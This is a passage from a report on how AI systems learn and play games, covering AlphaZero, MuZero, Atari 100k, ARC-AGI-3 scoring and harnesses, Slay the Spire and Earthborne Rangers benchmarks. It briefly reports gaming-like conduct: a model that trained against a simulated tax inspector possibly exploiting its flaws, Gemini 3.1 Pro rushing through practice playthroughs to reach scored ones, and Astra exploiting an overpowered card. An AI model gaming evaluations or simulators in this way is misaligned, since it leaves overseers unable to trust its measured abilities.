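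| Human tester, each Atari game | | About 2 hours |

The years depend heavily on the assumed pace. Someone who played a hundred very fast games of Go a day would need 575 years, which is still several lifetimes. The game counts come from the 2017 paper, in which training took 9 hours for chess, 12 for shogi and 34 for Go. (The Go run in the 2018 evaluation took 13 days.)

AlphaZero became famous for overtaking Stockfish after only four hours of training. By then it had completed about three-sevenths of its training steps. If it played at a steady rate, it had played some 19 million games, which would take a person about 10,000 years. It could play so many in four hours because 5,000 specialised chips generated games at the same time.

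MuZero's Atari score of 2,041 percent also reflects a difference in practice, since it compares a program that has played each game for the equivalent of ten years with a person who has played it for two hours. The person would presumably improve a lot in ten years too. But the person also brought prior knowledge to each game. An adult who sees a key and a locked door on the screen already has a good idea of what to do, while MuZero had to start from coloured pixels, so counting only hours of play makes people seem to need less experience than they do.

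### Human-level scores from two hours of play

Later researchers tried to train programs with much less practice. Their usual benchmark, Atari 100k, has 26 games and allows a program 100,000 actions in each. Each action lasts four frames, so the program gets 111 minutes of play per game (400,000 frames), close to the tester's practice time.

MuZero did poorly under this limit, with a mean of 56 percent in Ye and colleagues' version. They argued that points and results alone give its model too little to learn from, because a single number carries little information about how a game works. Their program, EfficientZero, also compares the hidden state it predicted with the one it computes from the actual next screen, which gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step. With this and two smaller changes, EfficientZero reached a mean of 194 percent and a median of 109 percent.

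The mean is misleading because EfficientZero's results were very uneven, a small example of jagged capability. It scored 1,432 percent in *Breakout*, where the player knocks down a wall with a bouncing ball, and that game alone contributes 55 of the 194 points. In *Alien* it scored 8 percent. It beat the tester in 14 of the 26 games, so "human-level" here describes only its average score.

In *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues passed the human mark with a program that does not look ahead. It uses a larger network, learns from each stretch of play many times, and periodically resets part of the network so that early experience doesn't have too much influence on later learning. Training takes about six hours on one graphics processor. They measured performance by averaging the middle half of all runs, which keeps games like *Breakout* from dominating the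 result. They noted, however, that no program had reached the tester's level in all 26 games without far more than two hours of play.

This was still true of some games in late 2026. The best program in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) averaged about 1,205 points in *Alien*, where the tester scored 7,128, and 292 in *Amidar*, where the tester scored 1,720.

### Why known games don't settle the question of unseen ones

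An *unseen game* is one that was in neither the system's training data nor its practice before the test. AlphaZero's method works for several games, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, credits it as the first to be both general and strong. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, and the chess copy can't express a move in shogi, because its network has outputs for 4,672 chess moves while shogi needs 11,259. To learn an unseen game, AlphaZero has to start again from random moves. DeepMind acknowledged in 2018 that AI systems often fail at even slightly modified versions of tasks they have mastered.

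One network can learn several games. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports a single model that scored 110 percent of the human level on Atari 100k. But the model still practised the games it was tested on, so its score does not show how well it would play an unfamiliar one.

The two-hour Atari programs come closest to the task in the bet, because each run begins with a network that has never seen the game. But the researchers had seen the games and could adjust their designs until the scores rose. Schwarzer and colleagues checked for this by running their program on 29 Atari games outside the benchmark. Their design choices helped there too, which suggests the choices were not just fitted to the benchmark's 26 games. The program's scores were lower on the additional games, which were significantly harder.

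All these programs also practise under unusually favourable conditions. They can lose thousands of times without consequence, because a simulator (here, a copy of the game running on a computer) starts a new round whenever they need one. They receive a clear reward, either points or a win. Someone learning an unfamiliar game may have to work out the goal, which is part of what ARC-AGI-3 tests.

### Competitions with unknown games

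The International General Game Playing Competition, an earlier attempt to test breadth, kept its games secret until the last moment. A group at Stanford University launched it, and it ran from 2005 to 2016. *Regular Games* (2025) says it was based on the belief that an intelligent program should be able to play any game it is given, not just one it was built for.

Entrants did not know which games their programs would play. According to *Ludii as a Competition Platform* (2019), a program often received the rules 30 to 120 seconds before play began, and then had 5 to 30 seconds for each move. Two minutes is about 0.4 percent of the time AlphaZero trained for chess, and AlphaZero used hardware that few entrants could have afforded. Programs therefore had to get most of their strength from reasoning about the rules.

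The organisers wrote the rules in a logical language with no built-in notion of a board, a deck of cards or even addition. *Experimental Studies in General Game Playing* (2020) explains that each game's description had to define these from scratch, which made it harder for programmers to build in knowledge of particular games. However, the language covered only turn-based games without chance or hidden information, which excludes poker and backgammon. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) proposed a more ambitious test of general intelligence that would draw games at random from a much more expressive language.

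The competition tested breadth more fairly than a match against Stockfish would, but it gave programs the full rules, so it didn't test whether they could discover them. It also didn't produce players as strong as AlphaZero. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), Silver, Hubert and colleagues called general game-playing systems "comparatively weak" and described a system that could learn to master any game as a longstanding ambition of the field.

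### Could any task with a simulator go the same way?

The need for so much practice may hardly matter, because a computer can fit 24,000 years of chess into nine hours. Programs might therefore become superhuman at any task that a computer can simulate and score. DeepMind suggested in 2018 that AlphaZero could master any game in which both players see everything, and Schrittwieser and colleagues hoped that MuZero would allow similar learning methods to be applied to real-world tasks that have no perfect simulator. Formal mathematics looks like a good candidate, because software such as Lean can reliably check proofs.

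The usual reply is that most work has neither a simulator nor a score. For example, an accountant who answers a letter from the tax authority eight months after filing a return can't send twenty million versions of her answer to see which works best, and she may never learn whether a different answer would have saved her client money. A company could build a simulated tax inspector, but a program that practised against it millions of times might learn to exploit its mistakes. Ye and colleagues mention a similar risk for programs that practise inside a model they have learned. They also point out that in robotics and healthcare, a method must be able to learn from little experience to be viable.

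MuZero only partly overcomes this objection. Its search doesn't need hand-written rules, but it learned its model by playing the real games, which supplied 20 billion frames per Atari game and reported every point scored. Learning a model of the accountant's job would likewise take a great deal of experience of that job.

The two-hour Atari programs are a better answer to the objection, because a program that needed only a few hours of practice could get that practice on the job. So far, though, they have learned this quickly only in games that keep score, and with uneven results. The objection is therefore still a strong one against extending these methods to most jobs, but it is much weaker against a system that already has broad knowledge from elsewhere and needs little practice, like the accountant on her first day.

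## ARC-AGI-3: small games whose rules must be discovered

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games that test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar game while playing it for the first time, without the years of practice that AlphaZero and MuZero had. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, released it in March 2026. The foundation's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes handmade games with "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals".

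ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) consist of static puzzles. The solver studies a few pairs of coloured grids and infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Language models struggled with ARC-AGI-1 for about five years, but in July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 percent on it and 90.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

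### What the player sees

Each game is played on a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. A language model receives the grid as text and replies with an action.

The player knows which actions are available and how many levels it has completed, but has to discover what the shapes represent, what the controls do and how to win. In March, the instructions to each model began, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win," and then explained only how to reply.

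In ft09, one of the public games, the screen shows coloured tiles, a few of which contain small patterns. Clicking on a plain tile changes its colour. With eight plain tiles and two colours, there would be 256 possible arrangements, and trying them all might take 255 clicks. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains that the patterns show which neighbouring tiles must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. A player who realises this can read the solution off the board and click only the tiles that are wrong. Of the ten people who tried ft09 in ARC Prize's tests, four completed the game and two never got past the first level.

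Every game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial, easy enough that random moves sometimes solve it, and later levels add rules and combine them with earlier ones. The game tu93, for example, starts as a maze and later adds guards and moving patrols. A player who gets stuck can restart the current level, but *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that each restart counts as an action.

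People have an advantage in Atari games because they recognise things such as keys and doors. ARC Prize tried to remove that advantage from ARC-AGI-3. Its designers could use ideas that people acquire very early in life, for example that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. They could not use letters, numbers, pictures of real objects or conventions such as green for "go".

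### How ARC Prize made the games and kept them secret

ARC Prize set up its own game studio. According to the benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the developers prototyped each game and tried it on colleagues, then on members of the public. They tested 414 candidates and kept 135.

The developers considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also ran random players for up to a million steps to make sure nobody could get through the later levels by luck.

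ARC Prize divided the games into three sets:

- 25 public games, with 183 levels between them, which anyone can play
- 55 semi-private games, on which it tests companies' models
- 55 fully private games, which it reserves for its prize competition

The semi-private games carry a small risk of leaking, because ARC Prize has to send their screens to the companies' servers. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately use different rules. Public scores are easy to fake. ARC Prize released a program that gets 100 percent on the public games by replaying human solutions. Official scores therefore come from the semi-private set, as do the scores below unless marked otherwise.

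### What "humans solve 100%" means

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, meaning that at least two of the about ten people who tried each game completed it. The figure doesn't imply that any one person completed them all, or that a typical person could.

Members of the public tested the games in 90-minute sessions at a centre in San Francisco. They received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they completed. Each had one attempt per game, with a limit of 30 minutes. The paper reports 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458.

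The second of these sources also lists the results for each public game. Across all of these games, players completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. All ten people who tried r11l completed it, but only two of fourteen completed bp35. The public games are the easier ones, so the rate on the private games is probably lower. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, wrote that humans "reliably score >90%", which is very hard to reconcile with these results. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester would have scored 48 percent.

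The forum contributor momom2 called the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and less than 1 percent for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had chosen its measures to get a striking result. This is a fair criticism of the comparison, because a game counts as solved for the human figure if any two people in a small group completed it, while the AI figure measures how efficiently a single system played. But it is too harsh on the claim that people can solve the games, since two first-time players completing a game is enough to show that.

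### The scoring rule

For each level, ARC Prize ranks the testers who completed it by how many actions they took, and uses the median as the human baseline. If the number of testers is even, it uses the slower of the two in the middle. The paper then gives this formula:

level score = (the smaller of 1.15 and human actions ÷ machine actions)²

Suppose four people completed a level in 12, 18, 20 and 45 actions. The baseline is the third-lowest count, 20. A machine that takes 25 actions scores (20 ÷ 25)², or 64 percent. One that takes 40 actions scores 25 percent, and one that never finishes scores zero. ARC Prize stops a machine once it has used five times the baseline, here 100 actions, so the lowest possible score for completing this level is 4 percent.

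If the machine took 16 actions, the ratio would be 1.25. The formula caps this at 1.15 and then squares it, which gives 132 percent, but the paper's text gives the maximum as 115 percent, as do ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* and *VISTA* (2026). The *Scoring Methodology* squares the ratio before capping it. The discrepancy affects only how much a fast level can make up for a slow one, because no game can score above 100 percent.

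The score for a game is the smaller of two numbers:

- the weighted average of its level scores, where level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on
- the total weight of the completed levels ÷ the total weight of all levels

In a six-level game the weights add up to 21. A machine that completes only the first five levels can therefore score at most 15 ÷ 21, or 71 percent, no matter how fast it is. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

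The squaring makes scores lower than many readers would expect. A machine that completed every level of every game but took twice as many actions as the baseline would score 25 percent.

### From 0.5 percent to 99.9 percent

| Model | When | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | March 2026 | 0.10% |
| GPT-5.4 | March | 0.20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% |
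| Claude Opus 4.8 | between March and July | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | by July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 3 September | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 3 September | 99.9% |

The March scores come from the April revision of the paper. ARC Prize originally used the second-best tester as the baseline, but switched to the median because a single lucky choice could determine the second-best result. It also raised the limit on level scores from 100 to 115 percent. It estimated that the two changes added about half a point to scores.

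A machine would score about 0.50 percent if it completed the tutorial level at human speed in six of the 55 games and failed every other level.

Some of the difficulty may have been in seeing the games rather than reasoning about them. ARC Prize disagrees, because a harness written at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score on a version of the game tr87 from 0 to 97.1 percent using the same screens. But *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote the logic of five public games as short strings of text, and the human advantage in the number of steps did not reappear. The paper calls the comparison crude because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial.

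Training on similar games may also explain the later gains. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, and The Decoder suggests that the company may have trained it on comparable puzzles, though there is no evidence it used the actual test games. On Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzles, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than that predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unusual way.

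When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on an earlier ARC benchmark, the model correctly translated the numbers in the puzzle into colours, although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour. It had presumably learned this from ARC puzzles in its training data. Similarly, an ARC-AGI-3 game can be new to a model that has practised on thousands of games like it. Such practice makes the model's scores weaker evidence about how it would cope with a kind of task that its developers never thought of. The scores are still meaningful, since people also bring experience of other games.

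### What each harness lets the model keep

ARC Prize produced both of GPT-6 Astra's scores by testing it on the same 55 games. The two tests differed in how much the model could remember between actions.

OpenAI described in July how the official harness, the basis of what ARC Prize now calls the Standard harness, handled memory:

1. The harness sends the model the current screen and a record of earlier screens, moves and replies.
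2. The model reasons privately, then writes a reply that contains its next action and any notes it wants to keep.
3. The harness carries out the action and adds the reply to the record. It discards the private reasoning.
4. When the record exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness deletes the oldest part.

A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record has room for about 42 screens. On a long level, the model can lose its early experiments before it finishes, keeping only what it wrote down.

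The Provider Adapter harness changes the last two steps. It keeps the private reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and passes it back to the model before the next action. When the conversation gets too long, the harness uses compaction, which replaces older material with a summary instead of deleting it.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and total costs at each reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies:

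| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

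With the adapter, the effort setting hardly matters. The difference between 98.6 and 99.9 percent is less than one game out of 55, so the benchmark is saturated under these conditions. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent. There should be little private reasoning to keep at that setting, which suggests compaction accounts for much of the improvement, but ARC Prize's table doesn't test compaction and keeping private reasoning separately.

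### Which figure describes the system?

ARC Prize originally held that official scores should involve no special harness, because a future AGI should not need outside help with a new task. Its early tests supported this. The Duke harness worked very well on tr87, but Opus 4.6 scored zero with it on bp35, a game the harness's designers had not seen. So a high score with such a harness may be largely the engineers' work.

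The Standard harness also treats every company's model alike. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including The Next Web, had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7 percent on that harness and Sol's 7.8 percent, which is still a large improvement in a few months. The test also arguably measures a real ability, because a model that could write better notes would lose less when the harness discarded its reasoning.

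OpenAI had argued for the other figure before Astra came out. It said the official harness made Sol work out the game afresh before every action, without access to its earlier plans. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens (the pieces of text a model produces). OpenAI uses both features in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, and did not design them for these games.

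Chollet accepted much of this argument. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but allows general settings available to every customer. He admits that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considers this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and costs. ARC Prize now publishes both figures and labels the harness.

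The 99.9 percent score is better for comparing Astra with people, because the human testers could also remember their thoughts between key presses, and the adapter gives the model no hints about the games. That score is also closer to what a customer can use. The 62.7 percent score is better for comparing models from different companies, at least until all of them have been tested with their own memory features. The gap between the two scores shows how much Astra depends on those features. Someone who builds a product around the model and manages its memory badly could get much worse results than they would expect from the higher score.

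### Completing a level, matching the median and beating the best

Completing a level shows that a system has discovered enough of the rules to win, possibly after a lot of wasted effort. Matching the median tester shows that it needed no more experience of the game than a fairly capable person did. Beating the best human is a higher standard, and the benchmark score can't show whether a system has met it. In the invented level, a machine that took 16 actions would get more than full marks even though one tester took only 12.

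Astra clearly met the second standard. In the adapter run at maximum effort, which scored 98.6 percent, it used fewer actions than the baseline on 96.0 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected even successful machines to need much more exploration than people. It now thinks a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as people once it has worked out a game's rules.

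The baseline is also higher than "median human" suggests, because it leaves out everyone who failed. Only two of the fourteen people who tried the game bp35 finished its last level, and the median for that level is the slower of those two people's results.

In other ways the comparison favours the machine. ARC Prize counts actions but not thinking, so a model can reason at length before each move, while the testers had at most half an hour per game. The testers also earned $5 for completing a game and nothing extra for using few moves. Many probably pressed keys to see what would happen when they could have worked it out by thinking longer.

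ARC Prize's report on Astra does not compare it with the fastest tester on each level, although the foundation has those results. Using half as many actions as the median tester might beat the fastest person on some levels but not others. Even a comparison with the fastest of ten members of the public would be weak evidence of how Astra measures up to the best players in the world. The score is also capped at 100 percent, so a superintelligence could hardly score higher than Astra did.

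People are still much cheaper than the 99.9 percent run, which cost about $342 per game. The testers cost $12.78 per attempt plus the $5 bonus, or about $35 per completed game at their 42 percent success rate on the public set. The human cost would be somewhat higher on the harder private games. ARC Prize adds that the testers' fees mostly pay for their time, and that the electricity to match a brain's energy use for a 90-minute session would cost about 0.6 cents.

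### What a near-perfect score supports

Astra can work out the rules and goal of a small, unfamiliar world, then reach the goal efficiently. Its notes from the game s5i5 support this interpretation. It invented a shorthand for the moving parts and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". A program that tried moves at random until something worked would not need such a plan and would have taken far more actions.

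This is the best evidence so far on the fourth task in Marcus and Brundage's bet, which is to learn almost any new video game. It does not settle whether AI can do this, because "almost any" includes large games with fast action, long stories and hundreds of hours of play.

When OpenAI launched Astra, it declared that AGI had arrived. ARC Prize did not agree, though its president Greg Kamradt described the result in OpenAI's launch post as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The foundation pointed out that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, and don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Knoop said there was not enough evidence to call Astra an AGI.

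ARC Prize had set this condition before it lost. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer it hired, had said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that saturating the benchmark would not mean that AGI had arrived. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that fails at one kind of game doesn't meet that definition, but one that succeeds may still fall short on other skills.

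At the end of October, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still reported the same two scores. In its September post, ARC Prize gave no name or date for a successor, but said it was exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to build a better one.

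## Long commercial games: Pokémon, Slay the Spire and Earthborne Rangers

The people who tested ARC-AGI-3 had half an hour per game. A commercial game can take fifty hours, and a poor choice in the first hour may do no damage until the tenth. Such games test whether a general model, not built to play them, can follow a plan through thousands of decisions. Repeated play can also show whether the model improves with practice.

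### Two finished Pokémon games

In the *Pokémon* games, the player explores a region of towns and caves, catching creatures and training them to fight. According to Planned Obsolescence, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, Claude Fable 5 finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of the same game, in about 50 hours. Ajeya Cotra thinks a typical ten-year-old would take roughly as long. These runs met her easier forecast about games.

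Her forecast didn't allow special training for the game, but it did allow a general-purpose harness that gave no more help than the one on Claude Plays Pokémon, a public stream of Anthropic's models playing. Cotra doesn't list what the harnesses supplied in these two runs, so it is hard to tell how much the models did themselves. Finding the way through a cave is difficult from screenshots alone, but much easier if the harness reports the character's coordinates or works out a path.

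Both games came out more than twenty years ago, and the models had almost certainly been trained on walkthroughs of them. The runs show that a general model can finish a long game, but they are weak evidence of how well it would learn an unfamiliar one.

### Comparing players by computation

Fable took about as long as a child might, but Cotra argues that it learned more efficiently, because a child's brain does far more computing in that time. She thinks the fairest comparison is the amount of computation each player needs to reach the same performance.

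Cotra assumes that the child's brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second and that a leading model uses about 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token. One second of the child's thinking then takes as much computation as 2,500 tokens, and 50 hours take as much as 450 million. She doesn't say how many tokens Fable used. If it wrote 100 tokens per second for all 50 hours, that would be 18 million, or 4 percent of the child's total, though the text and screenshots it read would add to this.

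The result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing speed, and published estimates differ by several powers of ten. If the brain performs only 10¹³ operations per second, the child's 50 hours took as much computation as 4.5 million tokens, and Fable was probably the less efficient player. The comparison also leaves out what each player learned beforehand. At Cotra's rate, ten years of childhood come to about 3 × 10²³ operations, and training a leading model takes far more. One could argue that it would be unfair to count all of that training against one game, because it also serves millions of other tasks.

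ARC Prize counts actions instead, because they show how much experience of a game the player needed. Actions seem the better measure of learning, since most jobs offer far fewer chances to practise than a game does. Computation is more useful for working out what the machine costs to run.

### SpireClimb: from base difficulty to the hardest setting

*Slay the Spire* is a single-player card game. Each turn, the player draws a hand of cards and spends limited energy on attacks and defences. Between fights, the player chooses a route across a branching map and adds cards to the deck. A player who dies starts again from the beginning, with different cards and enemies.

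Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, launched the SpireClimb benchmark in October 2026. A model has to play Slay the Spire through the screen, clicking on the right things and playing for long stretches without help. Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, reports that months earlier the leading models could barely win at all. By October the best models won more than 90 percent of their runs at the base difficulty, and GPT-6 Astra won 98 percent. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say this improvement took six months.

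*Slay the Spire* has 20 increasingly difficult settings, called Ascension levels, and its sequel, *Slay the Spire 2*, has 10. Each level keeps the handicaps of the ones before it. Untapped.gg's *Slay the Spire 2 Ascensions Guide* lists changes such as 25 percent less gold from enemies at level 3 and a curse at the start of every run from level 5. At level 10, the player must fight two final bosses in a row.

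At the original game's hardest setting, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20 percent of its runs and Astra 17 percent, while the other models won almost none. The three-point gap between the top two models could easily be luck, and each would have to play well over a thousand runs to show otherwise. Top human players win an estimated 85 percent of their runs.

The original Slay the Spire is nearly ten years old and has well-documented wikis, as METR (2026) notes. Epoch AI therefore also tested models on the sequel, which came out in March 2026. Astra won 35 percent of its runs at the sequel's hardest setting, where top players win about 95 percent. Astra scored higher on the sequel than on the original, but that doesn't mean it plays the sequel better, because the sequel's hardest setting may be easier. In *The Neowsletter* (2026), the developer, Mega Crit, replies to a player who calls that setting "a fair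 bit easier" than the original's.

Astra is still much better than the typical player. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* reports that humans win 16 percent of games at the sequel's lowest difficulty, less than half Astra's win rate at the highest. However, the human figure presumably includes many beginners.

Programs that practise only Slay the Spire do much better than general models. 8e9f's *Amber Eye* describes a hobbyist's program that learned the original game by AlphaZero's method, playing 13.8 million games in about a month on a desktop computer. A person playing nonstop at an hour per game would need almost 1,600 years to play as many. The program then won 90 of 100 runs at the top difficulty with one of the game's characters. AUTOMATON's *『Slay the Spire 2』の超難関アセンション10を「80％クリアできるAI」が誕生* describes AlphaDefect, which has a separate network for each of the sequel's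 six characters and learned from 14.2 billion decisions.

| Game and difficulty | Best general model | Program trained on the game | Top human players (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Slay the Spire*, base | 98% (Astra) | | |
| *Slay the Spire*, hardest | 20% (Sol) | 90% (Amber Eye, one character) | 85% |
| *Slay the Spire 2*, hardest | 35% (Astra) | 80% (AlphaDefect) | 95% |

With only 100 runs, Amber Eye's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83 to 95 percent, so it may or may not be better than the best human players.

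The human figures also reflect a lot of practice. GamesRadar+'s *Analyst proves "Slay the Spire 2 players are obsessed"* cites estimates that the average owner has played the sequel for nearly 84 hours and that about 65,000 people have played for more than 500. Cotra's harder forecast used a lower standard, the win rate of a top player after 50 hours, and required that the model had similar practice time and had not trained on guides to the game. She judged it unmet in August, before Astra's release. Astra's 35 percent may be closer to that standard than to the veterans' 95 percent, but nobody seems to have measured top players at 50 hours.

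### Earthborne Rangers: does practice help?

A win rate shows how well a model plays, but not whether it learned anything by playing. Epoch AI built another benchmark, EBR-bench, to test that. It uses *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure board game about exploring a wilderness. The game consists almost entirely of cards, so a model can play it as text. The part that Epoch AI uses has 21 objectives, and an experienced person takes two to four hours to play through it once.

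The models aren't retrained between playthroughs, so they can carry lessons forward only in their notes and in the summaries that replace older parts of a long conversation. If a model's notes are good, its later scores should rise.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes a July test in which GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played Earthborne Rangers 30 times. The models had the rulebook, a card database and a map, and they knew that only the last six playthroughs would count. None of them improved, and all stayed far below the 20 objectives that one experienced player completed.

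Their worst tactical mistakes involved fatigue, the game's version of damage, which removes cards from the player's deck. The in-game day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round and gets about 15 rounds a day, while random play loses 3.5 cards per round and gets about five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards per round and got fewer than eight rounds. They often pursued objectives without first dealing with the creatures draining their decks.

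The models also experimented too little. Players build a 24-card deck before each playthrough, and the strongest deck may be able to score twice as much as the weakest. Decks can be roughly sorted into 32 types, but each model used a single type for between half and all of its practice playthroughs. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended its last four practice playthroughs as quickly as it could to reach the scored ones.

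Later models have overturned the July finding. Epoch AI now compares a model's best score after eight practice playthroughs with its best score without practice. In July the difference was about zero or negative. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with practice in one experimental setting, and other leading models completed two or three more. Five out of 21 is a large gain, though it is the best result from several settings. There was also little sign that models would keep improving with more practice. Epoch AI stopped running 18-playthrough tests in September because the extra playthroughs hardly changed the scores. People, by contrast, can take dozens of playthroughs to master the game.

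Thirteen people also completed the test, each with up to 60 hours. Epoch AI recruited them through its researchers' contacts and paid them $30 an hour, plus a bonus of up to 50 percent for high scores. The best person achieved all 21 objectives. Leading models now beat the median person on average and occasionally match the best.

A single overpowered card complicates this comparison. Astra exploited it to get a perfect score in more than half its attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, the profile page of a researcher behind the benchmark. Epoch AI banned the card because it let a player bypass most of the tactics the benchmark was meant to measure. The ban is reasonable for tracking how well models learn the rest of the game. But finding a winning trick is part of learning a game, and the best human player had used the same card. Models now play without it, while the human scores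 date from before the ban. Epoch AI plans to keep running new models both with and without the card, which is the right solution.

The set-up may also understate what models can learn. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark in July, praised the game but wanted Epoch AI to make models reorganise their notes regularly and to warn them before a summary replaced older text. Epoch AI refused, because it wants to measure how well models manage without such help.

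Other tests suggest that models are getting better at learning from experience. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench*, a benchmark of long practical tasks with feedback, estimates that the learning speed of AI agents doubles about every three months. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), models have an hour to write a program that plays the strategy game *StarCraft*. The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it ran against strong opponents, although better models may choose to practise more. Astra's programs ranked first among those written by models, but won only 7 percent of their games against three of the best programs written by people.

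### Portal, with the clock stopped

In September 2026 an enthusiast called CozyBlaze had Astra play *Portal*, a three-dimensional puzzle game in which the player travels through linked holes they make in walls and floors. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that Astra finished the game with 3,336 tool calls, which would have cost $571 at OpenAI's standard prices.

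The game stayed paused while the model thought. Software then unpaused it, carried out a planned sequence of key presses and paused it again. With the pauses removed, the video lasts about two hours. A person playing *Portal* has to time jumps and react while falling, but Astra could stop in mid-air and think for as long as it needed. The software also supplied data on the character's position, which a person has to judge from the picture.

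Even with these aids, the model had to understand the puzzles and plan the solutions, so the result has some value. But the run can't show that Astra plays *Portal* as well as a person does under normal conditions. CozyBlaze also said the run should not count as a benchmark.

GPT-6 Astra showed a different weakness in *Minecraft*, an open-world game in which players gather materials and build. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports that Astra got further than any earlier AI in a 141-hour test by the evaluation company Vals AI. Then an exploding monster destroyed the chest that held its best equipment, and Astra spent the next several hours doing little except growing potatoes. An experienced player would have started collecting new equipment. A short puzzle game that restarts after every failure would not have exposed this weakness.

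### When is a game "unseen"?

A game is unseen only if the model has never practised it and its training data doesn't cover it, which is hard to guarantee for any game on sale. A model that has never played *Slay the Spire 2* may still have read which cards are strong, what each boss does and which route to take. The guide that lists the sequel's Ascension levels also recommends strategies for them, and GamesRadar+ cites an estimate of 7.9 million copies sold, so plenty of people write about the game.

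EBR-bench gives a rough idea of how much a guide helps. In July, Epoch AI gave models an experienced player's advice, and their scores rose by 2 to 3.5 objectives but remained well below the expert's. A later version of the guide, with step-by-step instructions, helped more. Reading can therefore replace some practice. A model that read a guide during training may not remember it in as much detail as one given the guide during the test, but testers can't easily find out what it remembers.

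One solution is to test AI on a game as soon as it comes out. For *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2*, ndwang (2026) spent $100 to have Claude play the sequel in the month of its release. This works only until the next models train on guides to the game. The programmer vjeux offers $10,000 for an AI that can beat the chess-inspired game *Gambonanza*, and reserves the right to switch to another game if this one gets into the training data. The AI may use only the screen and the mouse, and its software may not have knowledge of the game built in. It may search the web for how chess programs work, but not for how to win *Gambonanza*.

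The prize rules are a good model for keeping a test clean. But winning the prize would not show superhuman play, because the game has no time limit and vjeux beat it in about two hours on a casual first attempt.

### A test for superhuman play in new games

None of these results comes from a test that meets all the conditions for such a claim.

| Result | New to the model? | Same practice as the people? | Normal time limits? | Human comparison |
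|---|---|---|---|---|
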